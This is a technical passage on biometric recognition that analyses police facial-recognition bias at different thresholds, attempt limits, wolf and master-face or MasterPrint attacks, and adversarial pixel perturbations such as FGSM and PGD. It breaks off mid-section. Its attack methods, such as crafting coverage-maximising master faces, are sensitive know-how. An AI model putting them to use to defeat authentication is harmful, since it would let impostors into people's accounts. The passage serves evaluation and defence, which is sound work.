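A suitable threshold can keep false alerts rare in live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, so the ten false alerts came from roughly 3 million faces. These figures do not count people on the watch list who walked past unrecognised.

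### Why one threshold treats groups differently

The accepted region has the same angular radius around every enrolled template, but strangers' templates lie closer together in some parts of the sphere than in others. This can happen if few people from a group appeared in the training pictures, so that the network learned less about what distinguishes them, or if poor exposure removes detail from their photographs. The distribution of non-mated scores then differs between groups, so a fixed threshold falsely accepts a different share of comparisons in each. In Grother's figures, for example, the FMRs for young men from Poland and Ghana differed about fifteenfold at one threshold.

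As an illustration, suppose that in the two-normal system, non-mated scores average 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, while mated scores are the same for both groups.

| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 29 | 3.4 |
| 3.719 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,550 | 6.4 |
| 4.753 | 1 in a million | 1 in 95,000 | 10.5 |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. A higher threshold therefore seems less fair when judged by the ratio but better when judged by the number of people affected, which is more relevant to a person at risk of a false match.

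To meet NIST's rule, the operator has to set the threshold for the group with the highest FMR. Here that threshold is 4.219, which gives group B an FMR of one in 10,000 and group A about one in 80,000. The FNMR rises from 1.1% to 3.7% for everybody. A separate threshold for each group would avoid this increase, but Temoshok and colleagues rule that out as not feasible. The system would have to know each person's group, and an impostor could claim to belong to the group with the lowest threshold.

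### The UK Police National Database

British police use the Police National Database to compare photographs of unknown suspects, often from CCTV or phones, with pictures taken when people were detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million of these detention pictures, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review any candidate match, and the results count as intelligence rather than evidence.

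The Home Office commissioned a test of the algorithm, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches using mostly good-quality photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

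| Threshold | Enrolled person returned | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

As in the two-normal example, the ratio of the false positive rates for Black and White women grows as the threshold rises, from about 5 at 0.70 to nearly 100 at 0.80. The ratio at 0.80, which newspapers quoted, is very uncertain because the 82 White women account for about 800 searches, so their rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly one false positive. The rate for Black women is much less uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. That standard error is about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, which suggests that the false positives cluster around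 particular women.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the rate of correct matches differed between groups. The algorithm returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. A miss does not put an innocent person under suspicion, but it matters when the police are trying to identify a missing or dead person, which the Home Office lists among the system's uses.

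False positives in these searches harm the enrolled people whose pictures come up, because they may become suspects. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for the same mix of people as those arrested in England and Wales. The right-hand column below gives its estimate at a threshold of 0.70, and the middle column is calculated from its arrest counts.

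| Group | Share of searches | Share of top-ranked false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. White men, for instance, make up only 4% of the false candidates when all groups are searched for equally often. Even so, Asian men's share of the false candidates is almost four times their share of searches, and Black women's is about nine times. The shares will differ in actual use because the national database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

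It is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so its false positive rate at any given threshold will be higher than the table shows. If false matches are independent and the mix of people is the same, an FPIR of 0.2% against 180,000 images becomes about 19% against 19 million, and 2.7% becomes 94%. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the rate will still be higher with the larger database.

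### A threshold raised and lowered again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures come from internal council documents that the journalists saw. The laboratory's report confirms the bias and its dependence on the threshold, but neither that report nor the Home Office's summary covers the reversal.

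In its documents, the council accepts that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but objects that it made a once effective tactic of little use. The case for the lower threshold is essentially that missing a true match, which may leave a violent offender unidentified, is worse than taking up some of a reviewer's time with a false candidate. The Home Office adds that officers check every result and look for corroboration before acting. According to Wilding and Boffey, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

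Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, said that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is limited comfort, since nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Averaging the harm from errors over everyone also hides how much more of it falls on some groups than on others.

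Both percentages count true and false leads together, so the fall from 56% to 14% does not settle the dispute. If the police's photographs were as good as the laboratory's and the higher threshold was 0.90, the 14% would be almost all true matches, and nearly three quarters of the searches that had previously returned candidates would have returned only false ones. If the photographs were so poor that the higher threshold missed three quarters of the enrolled people, the same percentages would fit a system that had returned no false candidates, and the change would have lost 42 true leads in every 100 searches. The actual share of true leads among those lost is presumably between these extremes. The police could find it by taking the candidates that scored between the two thresholds and counting how many of them investigators later confirmed.

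The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm returns an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results with a threshold, the threshold in use is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

Oversight bodies learned of the problem late. Ministers learned of it in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had heard only in the week before the statement and was disappointed not to have heard earlier.

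### Replacement and inspection

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors of either kind on the same volunteers and custody images at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7,727, the algorithm returned 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

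This is a large improvement on the old algorithm, which had no error-free threshold, but it is weaker evidence about the national database. By the rule of 3, no false positives in about 3,900 searches is compatible with an FPIR of up to 0.08%, or up to about 0.5% for the 60 Black women alone. A list a hundred times longer will contain closer lookalikes, and CCTV stills will lower the mated scores, so the gap between 3,052 and 3,981 may narrow or close. The police need to find the threshold again using operational photographs and a full-size database.

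Cognitec responded that upgrades to its own software since version 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. If so, some of the harm came from running an old version rather than from the choice of threshold.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says they found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. Some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence, not evidence, and some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiry. In a small number of cases,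 officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. These findings weaken the main argument for the lower threshold, which depends on human review catching the extra false candidates. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which increases N and therefore the number of false candidates.

Earlier the same month, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would legislate for police use of facial recognition and set up an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

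## Estimating what repeated guessing can achieve

The FMR gives an impostor's chance of acceptance on a single try. Someone who finds a phone can try again, perhaps with another finger or a picture of another face. If the tries are independent, the formula for searching a list also gives the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^k,

which is roughly k × FMR as long as that product is small.

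### Attempt limits

Temoshok and colleagues set upper limits on k for US government logins. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 it must switch off biometric login. These limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system has presentation attack detection (PAD) that meets their requirements. At the FMR they require, one in 10,000, P(k) is 0.05% for 5 tries, 0.1% for 10, 0.5% for 50 and 1.0% for 100.

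The delays do little to stop a thief who has the device, since waiting them out takes about 23 minutes for all 50 tries and 45 minutes for all 100. An operator should therefore plan for the thief's chance of success at the overall limit, which is 0.5% for 50 tries and 1% for 100. For comparison, 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have only a 0.01% chance of success.

The limits count consecutive failures on one account, which leaves two gaps. Temoshok and colleagues recommend resetting the count whenever the rightful user logs in, so someone with daily access to a colleague's device and a large stock of different samples could make nine tries a day without reaching the limit of ten. Over 250 working days, those 2,250 tries would have a 20% chance of at least one succeeding. An attacker can also spread the tries over many accounts. One try at each of 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of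 opening at least one, though under these rules the attacker would also need each user's physical device.

Real tries are seldom independent. A thief who shows the camera the same face 100 times repeats nearly the same comparison, so the chance of success is much less than 1%. Differences between users also lower the average chance of success. Suppose one user in 100 has a template that matches 1% of strangers, and nobody else's template ever matches a stranger. The FMR is still one in 10,000, but 100 tries with different faces would have a 63% chance of success against a user with such a template and no chance against anyone else. Against a randomly chosen account, the chance is therefore 0.63% instead of 1%.

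If each try alone succeeds with probability FMR, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is at most k × FMR, even if the tries are dependent. To exceed this bound, an attacker needs samples that match more people than the average sample does.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Such samples exist among ordinary people. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, sorted the speakers in a NIST test of voice recognition into four classes. The system works normally for sheep, who are the majority. Goats often fail to match their own templates, causing a disproportionate share of false non-matches. Strangers match lambs' templates unusually often, and wolves' voices match unusually many other people's templates.

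To test whether these classes reflected real differences, they assumed that all speakers were alike and checked whether the scores contradicted this. They used only recordings of women made with one type of telephone microphone, so that sex and handset would not create false differences. One system compared every recording with every speaker's template, which gave 399,462 non-mated scores. They rejected the assumption at the 1% significance level in the tests for goats, lambs and wolves.

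The most goat-like quarter of speakers caused 75% of the false non-matches. That percentage is uncertain because it is based on about five errors at most, given a false non-match rate of 1% in no more than 535 mated comparisons. Doddington and colleagues think people probably vary continuously in each respect rather than falling into distinct classes. Some of the variation may come from the telephones people used.

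Wolves and lambs overlapped only slightly in this test (a correlation of about 0.26). In a face system that uses cosine similarity, the distinction almost disappears, because the score is the same whichever of the two images is enrolled. An image that matches many templates would also produce many false matches if someone enrolled it.

### The wolf attack probability

A human wolf is limited to the voice or face that he or she has, but an attacker can submit artificial samples too. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, therefore proposed measuring the worst case over every input that the system could receive. Let A(s) be the share of all people's templates that a sample s matches at the chosen threshold. The FMR is the average of A(s) over human samples, while the wolf attack probability is its maximum over all possible samples:

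WAP = max A(s).

The WAP is never below the FMR. An attacker who knows the matching algorithm completely but knows nothing about the victim's biometric sample has a probability of at most k × WAP of succeeding within k tries. No single sample can match more than a fraction WAP of the templates, so covering the whole population takes at least 1/WAP different samples.

Une and colleagues' fingerprint example shows how much the two measures can differ. Many fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. In the model they examined, a print has 400 possible minutia positions, and each minutia has one of four directions. A template contains 40 minutiae, and the system accepts a sample if at least 25 of its minutiae match the template in position and direction. An earlier analysis had estimated the chance of a random match at 2⁻⁸⁰, assuming that the attacker's sample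 also contained 40 minutiae.

Une and colleagues considered a sample with a minutia at all 400 positions. Each of the template's 40 minutiae then matches one in the sample by position, and the two agree in direction with probability 1/4. On average 10 pairs agree, and the chance that 25 or more do is about 2⁻²¹, or one in 2 million. If the system required only 10 agreements, this sample would match more than half of all templates. No real finger has a minutia at every position, and a simple limit on the number of minutiae would stop the attack. The earlier analysis mentioned this defence, but a matching algorithm alone does not include it.

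Une and colleagues found an even worse case in a published finger-vein matcher. The matcher labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image of only ambiguous pixels therefore has no mismatches with any template, and the matcher accepts it at every threshold. They call such an image a universal wolf. Their proof covers only the matcher, not the software that turns a camera image into labelled pixels. In a later laboratory experiment, an artefact built on this principle had a success rate above 50% against a complete experimental system, at a threshold where the equal error rate was 1.6%.

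The maximum is hard to calculate for a neural network because nobody can check every possible image. Published attacks give lower bounds. If someone has found an image that matches 5% of people, the WAP is at least 5%.

### MasterPrints

Phones have small fingerprint sensors that capture only part of a finger, so they store several partial prints of each enrolled finger and accept a sample that matches any of them. Roy, Memon and Ross (*MasterPrint*) studied how this affects security by looking for partial prints that match many people, which they named MasterPrints. According to *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019), they required a MasterPrint to match at least 4% of the other people in the data set.

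According to the researchers' own summary in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), five tries with five MasterPrints at an FMR of one in 1,000 matched 26.46% of users in a data set with 12 stored impressions per finger, and 65.20% in another with about 80. These figures are far above the 0.5% that k × FMR gives for five tries, but much of the difference comes from the number of stored prints. Five tries against 12 impressions make 60 comparisons, so even ordinary prints could succeed up to 6% of the time. Against 80 impressions they make 400 comparisons, and ordinary prints would succeed about 33% of the time if the comparisons were independent. By this estimate, choosing the prints well multiplied the success rate by more than four in the first data set but only by about two in the second.

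In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) generated prints instead of choosing existing ones. They trained a neural network to produce fingerprint images and searched its outputs for one that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, accepted for as many people as possible. They used half of the 720 people in the data set for the search and half for the test. The table gives the share of people matched when each has 12 stored impressions. The row for an ordinary print is 12 × FMR, the most an average print could achieve.

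| Samples tried | FMR 1 in 10,000 | FMR 1 in 1,000 | FMR 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary print, at most | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| One MasterPrint | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
| Five MasterPrints | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |
| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, a single generated image did almost as well as five MasterPrints. At one in 10,000, it matched only four of the 360 people in the test, so a strict threshold removes most of the risk.

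The image matched far fewer people with matchers that were not used in the search. At an FMR of one in 1,000, it matched 2.78% of people with one matcher and 3.61% with another. Bontrager and colleagues put its advantage on the first matcher at about 30 times, but they appear to compare the share of people matched with the FMR of a single comparison. The advantage is two to three times after allowing for the 12 stored impressions. Results also varied widely between the two matchers. Another image, modelled on inked prints, matched 23% of people with the first and 0.8% with the second.

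For a system that stores several templates per person, the FMR of a single comparison therefore understates the risk of a single try. The tester needs to measure false accepts against the full set of stored templates and repeat the measurement if the supplier increases the number of templates.

### Master faces and the failure to transfer

The same kind of search works on faces. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) describes finding master faces, images that match many people, in less than a day on a conventional computer. In 2021, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported that one such face could match 17% to 22% of people at an FMR of one in 1,000, about 200 times the expected share. Ten faces together matched over 40%, but the search for those ten had used the same people as the test. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel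 and colleagues suggested that master faces come from areas of the template space where many people's templates are close together. In their simulated presentation attacks, the images mostly kept their ability to match.

These results came from old networks and small data sets. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested both research groups' published images on six networks from 2019 to 2021, using three larger data sets. At an FMR of one in 1,000, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. The master faces matched at most 0.21% of individual pictures, against the 0.1% expected by chance, and their scores were distributed much like those of zero-effort impostors. They did no better on a data set that both groups had largely used to make them, so the failure seems to be due to the change of network rather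 than the change of people.

Terhörst and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that master faces will become less effective as networks improve. Suppose a network never matches two different people. As templates get longer, the number of people who fit on the sphere grows exponentially, but the number who fit around a single master face grows only roughly as the cube of the template's length, so the share of people that one master face can match shrinks towards zero. They calculated this for templates of 3 to 10 numbers and extrapolated to 512.

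The argument is weak for real systems because it assumes that the dense areas master faces exploit do not exist. If no two people matched, the FMR would be zero. The experiment is also narrow. It showed that images made for old networks fail on newer ones, but Terhörst and colleagues did not search for master faces on the newer networks, and they acknowledge that a network might be vulnerable to images made specifically for it.

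### Attack images as a coverage problem

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. Many organisations build their face login on a commercial recognition service and say publicly which one they use. An attacker can open an account with the same service and compare any pictures they choose. From these comparisons the attacker learns where the service's templates cluster, but nothing about the victim.

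Earlier searches looked for the single face that matched the most people. An attacker with k tries wants the k images that together match the most people, and these may not be the k best individual images. Suppose image A matches 10 people, image B matches 9 of the same people, and image C matches 6 others. B matches more people than C, but A and C together match 16 people, while A and B together match only 10.

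Geometrically, the task is to place k caps of fixed size on the sphere so that they cover as many people's templates as possible. This is a maximum coverage problem. Finding the exact optimum is impractical for large cases, but a greedy method can approximate it. The method picks the cap that contains the most templates, then the cap that contains the most of those still uncovered, and so on. These caps are guaranteed to cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the templates that the best k caps from the same candidates would cover.

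Paik and colleagues chose the caps using pictures of 93,431 people and then produced face images whose templates lay near the caps' centres. They tested the images on other data sets, against three open-source networks and Amazon's commercial face comparison service. Access to the Amazon service required a one-time payment of about $100, regardless of the number of tries.

### Success rates in 5 to 30 tries

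The table gives the results for 10,572 people from one of the two test sets. ElasticFace is one of the open-source networks, and "ordinary" means faces picked at random from a public data set.

| FMR | Tries | ElasticFace, ordinary | ElasticFace, crafted | Amazon, ordinary | Amazon, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.055% | 0.445% | 0.055% | 0.158% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.111% | 0.788% | 0.111% | 0.328% |
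| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.331% | 2.197% | 0.332% | 1.039% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.010% | 0.040% | 0.008% | 0.014% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.021% | 0.112% | 0.015% | 0.051% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.062% | 0.285% | 0.045% | 0.153% |

Across both test sets, the crafted images succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as ordinary faces at an FMR of one in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at one in 100,000. Including the other two open-source networks widens these ranges slightly, raising the top of the first to about 8.5 and lowering the bottom of the second to 1.63. The multipliers at the stricter threshold are imprecise because they are based on very few matches. For example, 1.75 is the ratio of 0.014% to 0.008% of 10,572 people, or about one and a half people to less than one.

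k × FMR is therefore no longer a safe upper limit for a modern face system, but the absolute risk remains small at strict thresholds. At an FMR of one in 1,000, by contrast, 30 tries matched 12.5% of people on ElasticFace and 7.4% on Amazon's service. Success grew almost in proportion to the number of tries. If that continued up to NIST's overall limit of 100, which Paik and colleagues did not test, the chance at an FMR of one in 10,000 would be about 3.5% on Amazon's service and 7% on ElasticFace, instead of 1%.

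A stricter threshold can make up for the attacker's advantage. On ElasticFace, ten crafted images at an FMR of one in 100,000 succeeded about as often as ten ordinary faces at one in 10,000 (0.112% against 0.111%), and on Amazon's service they succeeded less than half as often. How much the stricter threshold raises the false non-match rate depends on the pictures. When Paik and colleagues tightened Amazon's threshold by this amount, the rate rose from 0.30% to 0.33% on a standard benchmark, but from 4.4% to 6.3% on one that compares pictures of people at different ages.

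The advantage matters more in a system that searches everyone enrolled. If a set of images matches a share ρ of the population, the chance that it matches at least one of N enrolled people is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. Because the images are fixed in advance, the formula assumes only that the enrolled people are a random draw from the population. At an FMR of one in 10,000 on Amazon's service, five crafted images would have a 79% chance of opening the door to a building with 1,000 enrolled staff, compared with 42% for five ordinary faces. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the chances are 13% and 8%.

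### Assumptions and countermeasures

Paik and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" from the target system, which makes their attack more realistic than those that rely on similarity scores against the victim's template. But their test also favours the attacker, because they sent the images to the recogniser as digital files, with no PAD in place. If the system had its own camera, the attacker would have to print or display the images. They leave that case to future work, and they did not attack any installed system.

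Concealing which service a system uses would help, but not reliably. Paik and colleagues also made images using only an open-source network of their own and tried them on the other systems. At an FMR of one in 10,000, these images succeeded 0.8 to 3.4 times as often as ordinary faces on Amazon's service, and 1.7 to 6 times as often on ElasticFace. Modern networks therefore seem to share some of their dense areas. Terhörst and colleagues could not have discovered this because they used images made for older networks.

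As a countermeasure, Paik and colleagues propose that the service add random noise to the scores it returns, since small errors in the scores spoil the choice of caps. They did not test this. Their indirect evidence is that the attack worked less well on Amazon's service, where they had to estimate the similarity from a confidence score using an approximate formula. Noise would also inconvenience honest customers who use the scores to set their own thresholds. And if the service draws new noise for each request, an attacker can average it out by paying for repeated requests, so the service would have to add the same noise each time it compares the same pair of pictures.

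A human check, which an unattended login lacks, might catch some of these attacks. The crafted images looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnicities, so a guard comparing the submitted picture with the enrolled one would often notice the difference.

An operator can make a first estimate of the exposure from existing non-mated scores, without crafting any images. The tester picks the k samples that together match the most people in one half of the test population, then counts how many people they match in the other half. Using the same half for both steps would overstate success. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the DeepMasterPrint matched 29% of the people used to make it but 22.5% of the others. This estimate is a lower bound because a crafted image may match more people than any natural one. The test also needs many people. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a certification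 crew of 245 produces only about three false matches among its 29,890 pairs, which is too few to identify the samples that match most often, while 10,000 people produce about 5,000.

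## Calculating how small a change can reverse the decision

The guessing attacks above use images prepared without any knowledge of the victim. Someone who has a photograph of the victim, or who only wants to escape recognition, can instead alter a single picture until the decision changes. The size of the change needed depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how fast the score moves as the pixels change.

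### Robustness at one pair

Write a for the submitted image, y for the enrolled template and s(a) for the comparison score between them. The decision on this pair is robust for a budget ε if

s(a′) lies on the same side of t as s(a), for every image a′ with ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and the budget is the largest size the tester permits. Only the submitted image changes, since an attacker cannot normally alter the enrolled template. The definition covers every altered image within the budget, so finding one that gets the opposite decision disproves robustness, but testing a thousand that get the same decision does not prove it.

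Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that a robust decision is stable but not necessarily correct. If a system accepts a stranger with a score far above the threshold, that mistake may be very robust. Their overall measure is robust accuracy, the share of samples that the model decides both correctly and robustly at ε. In verification, calculating this share separately for mated and non-mated pairs is more informative, because a failure means evasion for mated pairs and impersonation for non-mated pairs.

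### Measuring the size of a change

If the 37,632 values of a face crop range from 0 to 1, one grey level of an ordinary image file is 1/255. The L∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight grey levels. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

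L∞ and L2 can rank changes in opposite orders. Moving every value by eight grey levels has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 6.1, while turning a single pixel from black to white has an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of 1.7. An L2 limit of 2 therefore allows only the single-pixel change, and an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the change to the whole picture.

A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixel values. For example, ε = 0.010 is 2.6 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 1.3 for networks that take values from −1 to 1. An L2 budget also depends on the resolution, since the same length spread over more pixels changes each pixel less.

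Neither measure follows human perception closely. A one-pixel sideways shift of a whole photograph is invisible but has a large L2 size. Zhang and Sun note that changes in brightness, position and scale matter in practice but do not fit such budgets well. They limit these changes directly, as in the earlier example of lens distortion.

### How the threshold divides the margin

In an illustrative case, a mated pair scores 0.70 and a non-mated pair scores 0.05. An evader must lower the first score to the threshold, and an impersonator must raise the second score to it. For any threshold between the two scores, these changes add up to 0.65. Raising the threshold reduces the change the evader needs and increases the change the impersonator needs by the same amount.

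| Threshold | Evasion margin | Impersonation margin | Evasion, in degrees | Impersonation, in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.342 | 0.358 | 0.292 | 24.4 | 17.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 17.7 | 23.9 |

Raising t from 0.30 to 0.45 swaps the two margins exactly. The middle row is a realistic setting. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many face systems accept angles of at most about 70 degrees, or a cosine of at least about 0.342.

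The margins of the weakest 1% or 5% of pairs are more useful for judging a system than the mean margin, because an attacker needs only one weak pair. Some non-mated pairs score just below the threshold, and an impersonator who can choose the victim will look for one of them.

### A guaranteed minimum

To turn a margin in score into a distance in pixels, one has to know how strongly the score can react to the image. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the score this means

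|s(a′) − s(a)| ≤ L × ‖a′ − a‖,

so a change that reverses the decision must have a size of at least

|s(a) − t| / L,

the margin divided by L. With cosine similarity it is enough to know L for the extractor, including the step that scales the template to length one. Since y also has length one, the score cannot change by more than the distance the fresh template moves. *LipSim* (2023) uses this property to guarantee the stability of a measure of image similarity.

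The formula is slightly different for networks that choose one name from a list. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and for L2 changes Brau and colleagues divide it by √2 × L, because one score can fall while the other rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for other ways of measuring the size of a change. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), improving the guarantee requires knowing more about the network than L.

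Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1 for L2 changes and the margin is 0.25. Then no change with an L2 size below 0.25 can reverse the decision. A change of size 0.25 is a third of a grey level per value if spread evenly over the crop, or 64 grey levels if concentrated in a single value. Even for a network this insensitive, the guarantee would cover only very faint changes to the whole picture.

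L is unknown for most networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but Brau and colleagues warn that it is usually far too pessimistic. With 50 layers that each stretch a change by at most 1.5 times, the product is about 640 million, so a margin of 0.25 would guarantee robustness only to changes of up to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true constant is normally much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

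Zhang and Sun note that calculating the constant L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method remains practical as the network grows. The alternative is a verifier, a program that takes one image and one budget and tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the decision. On networks as large as those used for faces, verifiers tend to return "unknown". Engineers can also design a network so that L is small and known, as a defence.

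Adding noise to pictures and measuring how far a network's output moves cannot establish an upper limit on that movement, because noise tests typical directions, and the output can move much further in the worst direction. *Envisage* (2026), a study of software that previews the results of nose surgery, ran this test on ArcFace, a widely used face network. In 255 noisy images, the median shift was 6 × 10⁻⁶ per unit of L2 change in the pixels. *Envisage* wrongly treats the 95th percentile of these measurements as an upper limit, and concludes that an edit with an L2 size of 10,000 shifts the output by at most about 0.12.

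### Estimating the worst direction

The gradient ∇s is a list of slopes, one for each of the 37,632 values, showing how fast the score rises as that value rises. For a small change, the score moves by approximately the sum of each slope times the change in its value. Under an L∞ budget, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. The largest movement is then

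ε × ‖∇s‖₁,

where ‖∇s‖₁ is the sum of the slopes with their signs removed. For an L2 budget, the corresponding estimate is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

In an illustrative network with 37,632 input values, the score's slope with respect to each value has a size of 0.0003, so changing one value from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.0003. The sizes of the slopes add up to 11.3, so changing every value by ε = 8/255 in the direction that raises the score moves it by about 0.35. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 8/255 × 0.0003 × √37,632, or about 0.002. The aligned change therefore moves the score 194 times as far as the random one, although both alter every value by eight grey levels.

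In the earlier example with t = 0.30, a movement of 0.35 is enough for impersonation, which has a margin of 0.25, but not for evasion, which has a margin of 0.40. Raising t to 0.45 swaps the two margins, so the same movement is then enough only for evasion. A margin of 0.25 requires a budget of at least 5.6 grey levels, and a margin of 0.40 requires at least 9.0. Random signs would have to produce a movement 137 times their typical size to cover even the smaller margin, so a tester could try them for years without finding the weakness.

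This is only an estimate, because the slopes change as the image changes. It uses the value of ‖∇s‖₁ at the original image, whereas a guarantee would need the largest value anywhere within the budget.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the estimate once. It computes the gradient at the original image and moves every value by ε:

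a′ = clip(a ± ε × sign(∇s)).

The sign is plus for impersonation and minus for evasion, and "clip" sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. This single step is close to the best possible if the slopes stay nearly constant within the budget. Otherwise, part of the step goes in directions that no longer help.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established as a standard attack, recomputes the slopes along the way:

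aₖ₊₁ = Π(aₖ ± α × sign(∇s(aₖ))).

Each step has a smaller size α. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, so the total change to any value stays within ε. Zhang and Sun give 20 to 200 steps as the usual range. This is a white-box test, so a buyer may need the supplier's cooperation to run it.

When PGD succeeds at some ε, the distance to the nearest reversal is at most ε. When it fails, the tester learns only that this search found no reversal. Brau and colleagues note that many published defences seemed to work until somebody attacked them with a better search. A successful attack therefore gives an upper limit on the distance, while the Lipschitz bound gives a lower limit, and for an ordinary face network the gap between the two is very large. In practice, the tester raises ε for each pair until the decision reverses, records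 the smallest ε that worked, and reports how these values vary across pairs.

### Why few errors under noise do not mean a distant boundary

Testing with random noise is much easier than running PGD, and a supplier may offer the results as evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates such results to the distance to the decision boundary.

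Suppose that the boundary between acceptance and rejection is flat near the image and lies at an L2 distance d. Noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The decision reverses when that number exceeds d. If this happens in a share μ of noisy copies, then

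d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. For the 37,632-value crop and σ = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, the distances are as follows.

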